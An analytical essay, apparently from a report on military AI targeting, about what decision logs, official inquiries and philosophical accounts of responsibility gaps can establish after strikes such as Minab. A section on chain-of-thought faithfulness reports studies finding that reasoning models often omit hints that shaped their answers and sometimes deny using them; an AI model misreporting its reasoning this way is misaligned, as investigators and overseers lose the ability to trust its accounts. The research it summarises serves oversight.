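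### What even a complete log cannot settle

A log can show that a warning appeared on a screen, but not that anyone understood it. The time a reviewer spent on a page is better evidence of carelessness than of care. Three seconds is too short to assess an old photograph, but a reviewer who left the page open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. The software could instead require the reviewer to type the date of the newest image before continuing. A correct answer would show that the reviewer had at least found the date.

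Investigators need the saved output to establish what the software recommended, because running it again may not reproduce the recommendation. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Even without this randomness, a change of hardware can alter the result. If a model recommends striking a depot in seven of ten new runs, investigators learn something about its tendencies but not what it recommended on the day.

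Investigators may not have the same model to run. In a January memo, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, ordered its AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. An inquiry that starts four months after a strike could find that the model has been replaced several times. Knowing the version number is then of little use unless someone has kept a working copy of that version.

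### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out steps before it answers. For example, it might write that it chose the depot because tankers supply patrol boats there. These steps may not be what produced the answer, so they may be unreliable evidence for an investigator.

Researchers call a model's explanation of its output faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It can include reasons that played no part in producing the output, or leave out something that did.

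*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common test that uses hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is not the model's first answer. They examine only the cases in which the model switches to C, because the hint probably caused the switch. Then they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

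A reasoning model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models deny having seen a hint that they demonstrably used.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This is worrying for targeting because an outdated "fuel store" label would look like a helpful clue, so a model may leave its influence out of its explanation.

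*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so searching the text for a mention can mislead. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look harder at answer C and find a good argument that really does decide its answer. An explanation that gave the argument but left out the hint would be incomplete but not false. The paper's experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

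*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests whether a model relies on its written reasoning by inserting errors into it and checking whether they affect what the model writes next. If an error changes nothing, the model was not relying on that step. The paper found that models sometimes bypass their written reasoning, and that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters.

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But an investigator would need evidence that a particular model does better before treating its explanation as a statement of what caused its output.

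If the model and its inputs still exist, investigators can test what influenced a recommendation by changing one input and running the model many times. Suppose it recommends the depot in 46 of 50 runs with the old label and in 9 of 50 without it. The label clearly has a strong influence, but this doesn't prove it was decisive on the day, since the model sometimes recommends the depot without it. The test is still much better evidence than the model's own account.

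### Secrecy, retention and records held by suppliers

Target logs contain secrets, including what a satellite can see and who informed on whom. Armed forces therefore have a legitimate reason not to publish them, but they can also use that reason as an excuse. Hashes partly solve this problem. In *Mandato*, the log contains only a hash of each sensitive value, and the operator can disclose the value later. An armed force could publish the hash of its target folder on the day of a strike. A year later, it could show the folder to a cleared investigator, who could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. If a value has few possible contents, such as "clinic" or "fuel store", an outsider could hash each one and compare the results with the published hash, so the program has to add a long random number to the value before hashing it.

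This only works if the armed force keeps the folder. To protect personal data, *aiAuthZ* erases the contents after a set period but keeps the hashes. The chain remains intact, and an auditor can still prove that someone made a decision and what it was. For a strike, the erased contents could include the photograph or the prompt. An inquiry could then prove that a commander approved the strike on the depot, but it would have no way to find out what he knew.

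Suppliers may hold some of the evidence, such as old versions of a model or records of how their engineers changed its settings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) advises officials to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts. If a contract doesn't cover this access, investigators may have to negotiate with a company that has reasons to worry about what they find. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy and reliance on private contractors among the concerns about British military AI.

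Even general information about military AI can become harder to get. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the Pentagon in November 2026 to share more about its renamed AI office, as it had under the old name.

### Whether logging costs too much time

Some officers will object that record-keeping slows operations. The Department of War's memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, though it does not mention decision logs.

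The objection is weak for most of the log, because software can save the data, the prompt, the screen and the times automatically. The memo itself orders the AI office to measure cycle times for its main projects, one of which develops AI agents for decisions from campaign planning to the strike. To measure how long a step takes, officials must record when it starts and ends.

If reviewers spend 30 seconds typing a reason for each of 1,000 targets, they will use 500 minutes, only about 5 per cent of the 9,600 minutes that ten reviewers had in the earlier example. But reviewers in a hurry will soon paste the same sentence every time. "Supports objectives" fits any target on the list, so an inquiry could learn nothing about the depot from it.

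It would work better to require a reason only when reviewers dismiss a warning or choose a more destructive option. The form could ask for a fact that differs between targets, such as what the newest image shows at the entrance. Boilerplate reasons can also be evidence. If 940 of 1,000 reasons are identical, investigators can fairly doubt that anyone considered the targets individually, and can ask the supervisor who received them why that seemed acceptable.

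### Existing duties to keep records

The United States adopted five ethical principles for military AI in 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies" and data sources, according to the Department of War. This mainly requires armed forces to document how a system works. They could do so with technical manuals and still have no record of what a reviewer saw when assessing a particular strike.

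The principle has survived the January memo, at least on paper. The memo redefines "responsible AI" and requires the AI office to bring existing policy into line with it, but does not revoke the 2020 principles. Defense One (2026) interpreted the memo as treating "responsible AI" as one of the obstacles to remove, though the text is less direct. The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, still describes the 2020 principles as the basis of the Pentagon's approach.

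Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division in charge of putting them into practice had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378.

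NATO adopted its own principles in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. They call for clear human responsibility, and one covers explainability and traceability. Like the American principle, they do not specify what a log must contain or how long to keep it.

Britain's rules are more detailed. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. Staff must record the provenance of data from collection until the AI receives them, and must keep version control of all data that influence its output. Where AI advises an operator, identifying alternative sources of information is good practice but not required. JSP 936 says it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a system reached an individual decision, and relies instead on testing the system's overall performance.

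An inquiry could use these records to establish where the description "fuel store" came from. But JSP 936 does not explicitly require anyone to log each operational decision, what appeared on the screen or who dismissed a warning. The internal policies that the public version mentions without naming may require this. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide for teams that develop military AI. Separate guidance for suppliers recommends model cards and system cards, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as structured records of models and systems. These cards also document the software in general, not its use on a given day.

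JSP 936, which remains in force, is what the UK Ministry of Defence calls the principal policy framework for its use of AI. It is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. That month, a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify what AI produces, according to Thomas (2026) in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. The ministry might therefore struggle to find out whether an error in a policy document came from AI, although this finding does not cover target folders.

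The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a log like the one for the depot. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Suppliers and users generally have to keep logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many strike inquiries. The Pentagon, for example, had still not released its findings on Minab after nine months.

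None of this applies to targeting software, because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same recognition software to police and to an army may have to build logging functions for the police. The army could then switch them on, but the Act does not require it to. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

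## What official investigations have been able to establish

Even a good log is of little use if nobody orders an inquiry, or if the commander who receives the findings does not release them. After an American strike, the military controls almost every step from the first damage assessment to the published report.

### How a US military inquiry works

Analysts begin with the damage assessment, which has three phases. In the first two, they establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. In the third, they review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The DIA almost always does the third phase, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The assessment mainly measures military effect, so a precise hit on the wrong building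 can count as a success in the first phase.

Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* describes the separate process for handling reports of civilian harm. Many inquiries end once staff have decided whether the strike probably harmed civilians, without establishing why it did. To find out why, a commander appoints an officer to conduct an investigation, often called a 15-6 after the Army regulation that governs it.

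| Step | What it is meant to settle | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage assessment, phases one and two | Did the weapon hit the intended target, and what did it damage? | The command running the operation |
| Damage assessment, phase three | What does all the available intelligence show? | Usually the DIA, normally at the command's request |
| Initial review | Were American forces operating at that place and time? | The command's staff |
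| Civilian harm assessment | Is it "more likely than not" that the operation harmed civilians? | The command's assessment cell, or a unit with no direct part in the incident |
| Command investigation | Whatever the appointment order asks | The commander who appoints the officer |
| Review of the findings | Are they sound and complete? | The same commander |
| Discipline | Should anyone face a penalty? | Commanders, or criminal investigators and prosecutors if there may have been a crime |
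| Publication | What may the public read? | The Pentagon and the command |

The appointment order can determine the result before the officer interviews anyone. Suppose the missile has destroyed the imaginary clinic. If the commander asks only whether the missile crew followed their orders, the officer can truthfully report that they did. If the commander asks why the database listed the building as a fuel store, the officer has to find the imagery analyst and the official who never received her note. Just Security lists more than a dozen questions that a good order should cover, including why any error in identifying the target occurred and how the military first learned of the harm.

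The officer then interviews the people involved, examines the records and writes findings and recommendations. This is an administrative inquiry, so if the officer finds evidence of a crime, he or she should pass the case to military criminal investigators immediately. Otherwise the report goes to the commander who ordered it, who can reject its findings or send it back for more work. Pentagon rules on independence cover the units that assess civilian harm, but do not require an investigating officer to come from outside the unit involved.

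The Just Security article draws on a 2020 study of more than 200 such investigations. The study's researchers found that investigating officers often came from other duties without training in interviewing, and that they relied mainly on the military's own records, some of which were flawed or outdated. They rarely visited the site or spoke to survivors. In a case like Minab, an officer who worked this way might check an old target record against other records copied from it.

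### Vincennes, Kunduz and Kabul

Investigators had much better evidence in some cases than in others, but this did not determine whether anyone faced discipline.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that survived | Combat system recordings, interviews | Gunship recordings, messages, interviews | Drone video, interviews | Satellite images, target databases, interviews; software logs unknown |
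| What it showed about knowledge | The crew believed the opposite of what their system recorded | Headquarters had the hospital's location, but the aircrew did not use it | The strike team misread what they saw | Reportedly, one analyst had identified the school, but target developers did not know |
| Who was held to account | Nobody | 16 people, without criminal charges | Nobody | Nobody publicly |
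| What was published | A censored report after 47 days | A censored report after 209 days | A spoken summary after 66 days | No findings after 271 days |

On 3 July 1988, during a clash with Iranian gunboats, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showing that the airliner had been climbing. It had also been transmitting a civilian identification code, although a crew member had reported a military one.

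Without the tapes, Fogarty would have had several witnesses who agreed but were wrong. The tapes recorded what the system had measured, but they could not show what each man had read from his screen. The displays did not show how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing successive readings during a battle. Fogarty concluded that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. This is plausible, but no recording could confirm it.

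Fogarty recommended a mild letter of censure for one officer, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised against it, and the Defense Secretary agreed with Crowe. The public learned the airliner's path within weeks, but the inquiry left people with a wrong idea of where the ship had been. The Navy had said it was in international waters, and Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992, four years later, that it had been in Iranian waters. He did so on television.

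On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the charity that ran the hospital, had given American forces its coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. Headquarters had the list, but the gunship's crew had taken off in a hurry without it, and a data link had failed, so headquarters could not send it to them. The crew were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates they had for that building led them to an open field, and they chose a large building nearby that roughly matched a verbal description of the target.

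Shortly before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they had chosen. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not check the coordinates against it. MSF telephoned during the attack, but the officers involved did not realize the mistake until the gunship had stopped firing. Unlike the people in the imaginary clinic case, the headquarters staff could have identified the mistake by comparing two sets of coordinates, and they had the power to stop the attack.

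Records of the times and messages survived, so investigators could establish who had failed to do what. In April 2016, Central Command announced that 16 people, including a general, had received administrative or disciplinary penalties, such as reprimands and removal from command. It published a long report with the names blacked out. MSF had asked for an independent international inquiry, but none took place, so outsiders had to rely on the evidence the military selected.

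Journalists did much of the early investigation of the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The strike team had followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing to attack the airport. American officials said they had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives. The New York Times then reported that the missile had killed ten members of one Afghan family. The Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days after the strike.

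Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case from outside the units involved. He found errors in how the team carried out the strike, communication failures, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child in real time. The Defense Secretary later accepted his commanders' advice to discipline nobody.

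Said's full report was secret, so outsiders could not properly assess its finding that nobody broke the law. The New York Times later sued and obtained part of an earlier military inquiry, which showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, almost three weeks before officials publicly admitted any mistake.

These cases give little support to the idea that better evidence leads to discipline. Investigators had detailed recordings in all three, but commanders punished people only after Kunduz, possibly because the crew and headquarters there had skipped identifiable procedures. In the other two cases, investigators mostly blamed misperception, which is harder to treat as a breach of duty. Three cases are too few to test this explanation, and the commanders' attitudes may matter just as much.

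### The Minab inquiry

Pentagon analysts moved quickly at first, finishing the first two phases of the damage assessment within a week. Their findings indicated that American forces had hit the school. On 10 March 2026, a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). Three days later, Hegseth announced that Central Command had designated a general from outside the command as investigating officer. The Pentagon has not named the general.

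The general reportedly submitted the findings in April for review by Central Command, whose own officers had created the coordinates for the strike. Appointing an outsider made the fact-finding more independent, but the general had no power over what happened to the report afterwards.

By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the third phase of the damage assessment. Three anonymous sources told Cohen that skipping this phase was unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. They also said Central Command had "locked down" the information from the interviews so only a handful of officers could see it. Commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

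An unnamed US official gave a different explanation, saying the Pentagon meant the independent inquiry to replace the third phase. The official said the two could not run at the same time because the case needed investigators with no ties to Central Command or to the agencies that might have had a role in the strike. The official attributed the delay after April to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

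This explanation is partly reasonable, because the DIA reportedly supplied the outdated information and so should not have been the only judge of what went wrong. But a third phase is not supposed to assign fault. One of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead, and that the investigators could have used the DIA's work as evidence. A sensible compromise would have been for DIA analysts who had never worked on Minab to compile the images and for the outside general to interpret them. The official's explanation would be stronger if the general's team had examined the same material, but the public does not know whether it did.

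Cohen's sources suggested a less flattering motive, saying that senior leaders did not want a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year, a third-phase DIA assessment, which the agency had started without an express request from Central Command, contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. After the press reported the results, Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency's leaders, and its director later lost his job. Their account would explain both the missing order and any reluctance at the DIA to start without one. But no published document shows why anyone withheld the order, and the sources may resent the agency's exclusion from the inquiry.

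Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. Six Democratic senators demanded an explanation in March, and about two dozen wrote again in the summer, arguing that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Lawmakers renewed the demand on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

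*Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation. Amnesty International USA reported that the restriction also covered two investigations into civilian harm in Yemen and unedited videos of American attacks on boats. The bill has no legal force until both chambers pass it and it becomes law. Even then, a defence secretary might accept less travel to avoid publishing an embarrassing report.

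Officials have promised publication several times without giving a date. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the case complex in May and said the findings would be public once the inquiry was finished. Hegseth said in June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the small, openly critical outlet Crust News, summarises an October Bloomberg article, which reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

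If Bloomberg's account is right, the complexity of the case cannot explain the last part of the delay. An investigator may need another month to trace a database error from 2016, but an election date does not affect how long that work takes.

### Whether these cases are typical

Senior officers investigated all four strikes, which received worldwide attention. Most reports of civilian deaths get far less scrutiny. The best evidence on ordinary cases comes from Azmat Khan's 2021 study for The New York Times, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The newspaper used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of possible civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018.

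The military judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, or about 16 per cent. Assessors recommended a full investigation in at most 25 of the credible cases (fewer than 12 per cent) and identified one "possible violation" of the rules of engagement. No document contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary measure, and fewer than 20 of the assessments had previously been public. The Kabul inquiry was unusually thorough and open compared with these assessments, although its report was secret and no one was disciplined.

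The documents behind these figures are assessments, whose main purpose is to decide whether civilians probably died. Assessors who are not asked about wrongdoing will rarely report it, and a later investigation might have led to discipline that these files do not show. The newspaper also had fewer than half of the known assessments. But commanders could only discipline people for mistakes that had been investigated, and the low number of recommended investigations suggests that few were.

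Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told the newspaper that an honest mistake made with the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline. This principle is fair and fits Thompson's account of when ignorance excuses. But applying it requires establishing whether better information was available, and the assessors rarely tried to identify root causes.

Military officials also made little effort to find witnesses. Across all the files, they had interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. Khan and her colleagues visited the sites of 60 credible cases, and in 35 of them located the exact point of impact and found people who had been there. The journalists had the advantage of visiting after the fighting had moved on, but their results suggest that witnesses could have supplied much of what the military did not know about these strikes.

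Assessors often rejected a report because the military had no record of a strike at that place and time. If an officer had logged the wrong village or failed to log the strike, that error could count as evidence against the survivors. Assessors also dismissed reports because video showed no bodies, although the footage was often too short to be conclusive and could not show people under rubble. The military reported killing 85 fighters in the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where villagers were sheltering and had killed more than 120 of them.

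Nobody seems to have searched the files for patterns until the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University began a study in 2018. Larry Lewis, who worked on it, told the newspaper that almost all his findings had been cut from the report. An inquiry into one strike can treat the failure to notice a playground as bad luck, but dozens of similar cases would make it much harder for senior commanders to call the next one unforeseeable.

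### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had begun to address some of these weaknesses. It issued a plan and a formal instruction directing staff to consider evidence from journalists and aid groups, and in late 2022 Congress directed the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. An investigating officer with no experience of civilian harm could ask the centre for help. Hegseth later cut the centre's staff, and the Pentagon also cut civilian-harm staff at the regional commands.

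These cuts affect inquiries as well as the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, whose office had been updating that list, was the centre's branch chief for civilian harm assessments. At Central Command, the specialist team reportedly fell from ten people to one, and the workload rose sharply. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, according to O'Connor. If one strike in 100 led to a report of civilian deaths that Central Command had to assess, one person would have 130 reports to assess in about 20 working days, or six or seven a day, while a team of ten would have had 13 each for the month.

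Minab was probably less exposed to this problem than smaller strikes, because a general running a dedicated inquiry could obtain staff from elsewhere. Cases with two or three deaths and no foreign journalists are at greater risk and may never get past the initial review. No public evidence yet shows how often this has happened in Iran. It is also unclear how much the centre would have achieved, since the failures Khan documented predate it and it had only a few years to show results.

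### What was unknowable, unexamined or undisclosed

Trump said in July that he did not think there could "be a conclusive report" on Minab. He conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be "AI generated". In March, he had said he would accept the Pentagon's results, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. His doubt is reasonable for a few questions about the strike, but somebody in the US government either has or could look for the answers to most of the others.

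| Question about Minab | Where an answer might be | Why the public does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| How many missiles did American forces aim at the school? | Mission and launch records | The Pentagon has not disclosed it |
| Who approved the target, and which warnings did that person see? | Interviews and any saved screens or messages | The Pentagon has not disclosed it |
| What did all the satellite images and other intelligence show? | Agency archives | The DIA had not been asked for its full review by early July; the general's review is secret |
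| Exactly how many people died? | Hospital, burial and school records in Iran | Iran restricted access, and some remains were unrecognisable |
| Did Claude influence the choice of target? | Saved prompts and outputs, if they exist | The Pentagon has not said what it kept |
| Would the approver have refused with a current photograph? | Nowhere | No record can settle what someone would have done |

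The number of missiles is an example of how easily these categories can be confused. The Associated Press lists it among the remaining mysteries because it was close to unknowable for reporters, who could not work it out from images of the rubble. The force that launched the missiles should be able to find the number by checking a record.

Questions that investigators could have answered can become unanswerable with time. If nobody interviews an officer within a few months, for example, he may forget whether a warning appeared. The Minab interviews took place early, so they may have preserved some of this evidence. The possible loss of software records is more worrying, because without saved prompts and outputs, a later inquiry might be unable to find out whether or how the American military used Claude to choose targets in Iran. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that he did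 not know, though he maintained that a human had made the final decision.

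## Whether anyone is to blame when no one knew enough

An inquiry may have every record it needs and still find that everyone followed the rules. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is to blame in such cases, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind.

A new version of the imaginary strike on the fuel depot can test their arguments. One of the depot's buildings became a clinic two years ago. The manager of the target database must review each entry every five years, and he last reviewed this one three years ago, when it was correct. The software ranks the depot highly because of his entry. The reviewer must compare the recommendation with the entry and with the newest image on file. She does so carefully, but the image is also three years old. The commander must read each summary and confirm that both checks are complete. He does this before approving the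 strike, and the missile kills 20 people. A relief-planning office in the same command keeps a list of local clinics that includes the one at the depot, but no rule requires anyone to compare it with the target list.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn were making it impossible to hold anyone responsible for some harms. Like Thompson, he thinks responsibility requires knowledge and control. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

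Matthias thinks a machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed, and nobody in the building chose those settings either. Such errors are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error.

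In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies this reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom we should put on trial. Together, the two papers give the following argument.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. An autonomous weapon chooses its targets in ways that its programmers cannot predict and its commander does not control.
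3. The programmers and the commander are therefore not responsible for its choices.
4. The weapon is not responsible either, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible.
6. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the last step by arguing that we owe even enemies this much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family members and why. He accepts that we could decide to hold the commander responsible, as we do when an artillery shell lands off target. But the more a weapon chooses for itself, the more holding him responsible would punish him for something he did not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

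### What is left of the argument when a person approves

Decision-support software does not choose the target in Sparrow's sense. The commander in the depot case could have refused, and the clinic would still be standing. He therefore had control, so the argument has to rest on his lack of knowledge.

Sparrow saw that a version of the problem would remain. He describes fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons labelled friend or foe. A pilot who fires at an icon makes the final decision but relies on the computer to identify what is there. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon was wrong, and leaves the question open.

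Matthias is more pessimistic about human checks. He points out that if we could supply an expert to verify every result, we would not need the machine. He also thinks a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow. He is partly right about targeting, because Maven would save far less staff time if somebody rechecked every target from scratch. But an armed force could still recheck some targets, and it chooses which ones.

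The argument works without the premise that the machine learns. If the software in the depot case were a simple sorting program, an old entry would still have misled the reviewer. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) make the general point that bureaucracies and companies could leave nobody to blame long before machines could learn. They think AI makes the problem worse by adding participants and making the reasons for a result harder to explain.

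Sparrow's last step is also weaker here. He concedes that nobody can justly be held responsible for some accidents in war, and he objects only to a means of fighting that typically produces them. By this standard, one clinic destroyed through innocent ignorance would not make decision support unethical, but a targeting process might be unethical if investigators regularly found that nobody could have known better.

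### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who discuss "the" responsibility gap mix up four problems. The table applies their distinctions to the depot.

| What may be missing | What it means | In the depot case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone who took part has an excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The reviewer cannot explain to a colleague why the software ranked the depot above other targets |
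| Public accountability | Officials who explain their conduct to a public body | The command tells the legislature that the supplier will not disclose how the ranking works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | The database manager thinks his duty ends with the five-year review |

These problems can occur separately. The Pentagon's failure to publish its findings on Minab is a gap in public accountability, but it is no reason to think that nobody was culpable. Conversely, a command could publish everything about the depot, and readers might still conclude that nobody deserved blame.

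Active responsibility concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully, but may still use it unlawfully because they lack technical training or have not learned to resist pressure from their superiors. Teaching them the law again would not help. The database manager, by contrast, is able to do more than his rule requires but does not see it as his job.

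A lack of culpability matters partly because people who design and run a system have less reason to make it safe if they can regularly avoid blame. But the reviewer would not have learned anything about the clinic from a reprimand. In the depot case, the most useful change would be a rule requiring someone to compare the target list with the relief office's list, and a command can adopt such a rule without first finding anyone to blame.

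### Blame for an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to see a pedestrian in time, but we still blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers reason similarly about culpable ignorance, in which someone is to blame for not knowing a crucial fact. They call the earlier act or omission that caused it a "benighting" act.

For decision support, this is the strongest reply to the gap argument, because strikes involve so many earlier choices. Somebody decided that five years between reviews was enough and that the reviewer could rely on images already on file. Somebody else bought the software and set the number of targets that staff had to process each day. Matthias himself allows for this kind of blame, noting that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, even if it is not responsible for stranding the executive.

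In the depot case as described, the reply may not identify anyone to blame. The database manager did not write the five-year rule. If the official who wrote it had tested a sample of entries and found that almost none went wrong within five years, her decision was reasonable too. We can keep looking for an earlier fault, but we may never find a person who should have known better.

Suppose instead that an audit told the commander six months before the strike that 3 per cent of entries last reviewed more than two years ago were wrong, and he kept the old rules because new images would have delayed the campaign. If his list contains 90 such entries and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 94 per cent. He still did not know about the clinic, but his ignorance now results from a choice he made after being warned of the risk. He may have a defence, for example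 if a delay would have led to many more deaths, but he can no longer plead simple ignorance. The reports of ignored warnings before the strike on Minab matter for the same reason.

It is harder to say what he is to blame for. A second commander might have received the same audit and made the same choice, but had no clinic on his list. If we blame only the first commander for the 20 deaths, part of his blame depends on luck. If we blame both equally for the risk they took, nobody is to blame for the deaths themselves, which the families may find hard to accept.

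### The commander's control over risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defends holding commanders responsible for risk. His argument, which is about autonomous weapons, depends on an exact definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if he gave the order and would not happen if he did not.

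Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. He controls whether the region is exposed to the drone, but not whether it bombs one particular lorry, because in a similar situation it might have bombed a different one. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

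With decision support, the commander's control is more direct than this. The missile destroys those buildings if, and only if, he orders a strike on the depot, so by Himmelreich's definition he controls the destruction of the building that is now a clinic. Himmelreich gives almost the same example, in which a commander orders a weapon to bomb a specific compound at a specific time.

Himmelreich thinks commanders will usually meet the remaining condition, knowledge, as well, because anyone can foresee that some targets will turn out to be illegitimate, and because we rightly expect people to find out more when lives are at stake. His argument is convincing if responsibility means having to answer for a decision. He gives the example of a mountain rescue leader who orders a risky rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, even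 if it was a good one.

It is less convincing as an argument for blame, and Himmelreich does not claim that it settles the question. Everyone knows that some database entries are wrong. If knowing this were enough to make a commander blameworthy, he would be to blame for every mistaken strike, however careful he had been. In the original depot case, Himmelreich's account implies that the commander owes the families an explanation. To blame him, we would need something like the audit. Himmelreich also leaves open what difference it makes that complex military organisations make decisions collectively, which is the main difficulty in targeting.

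### Whether the technology creates a gap

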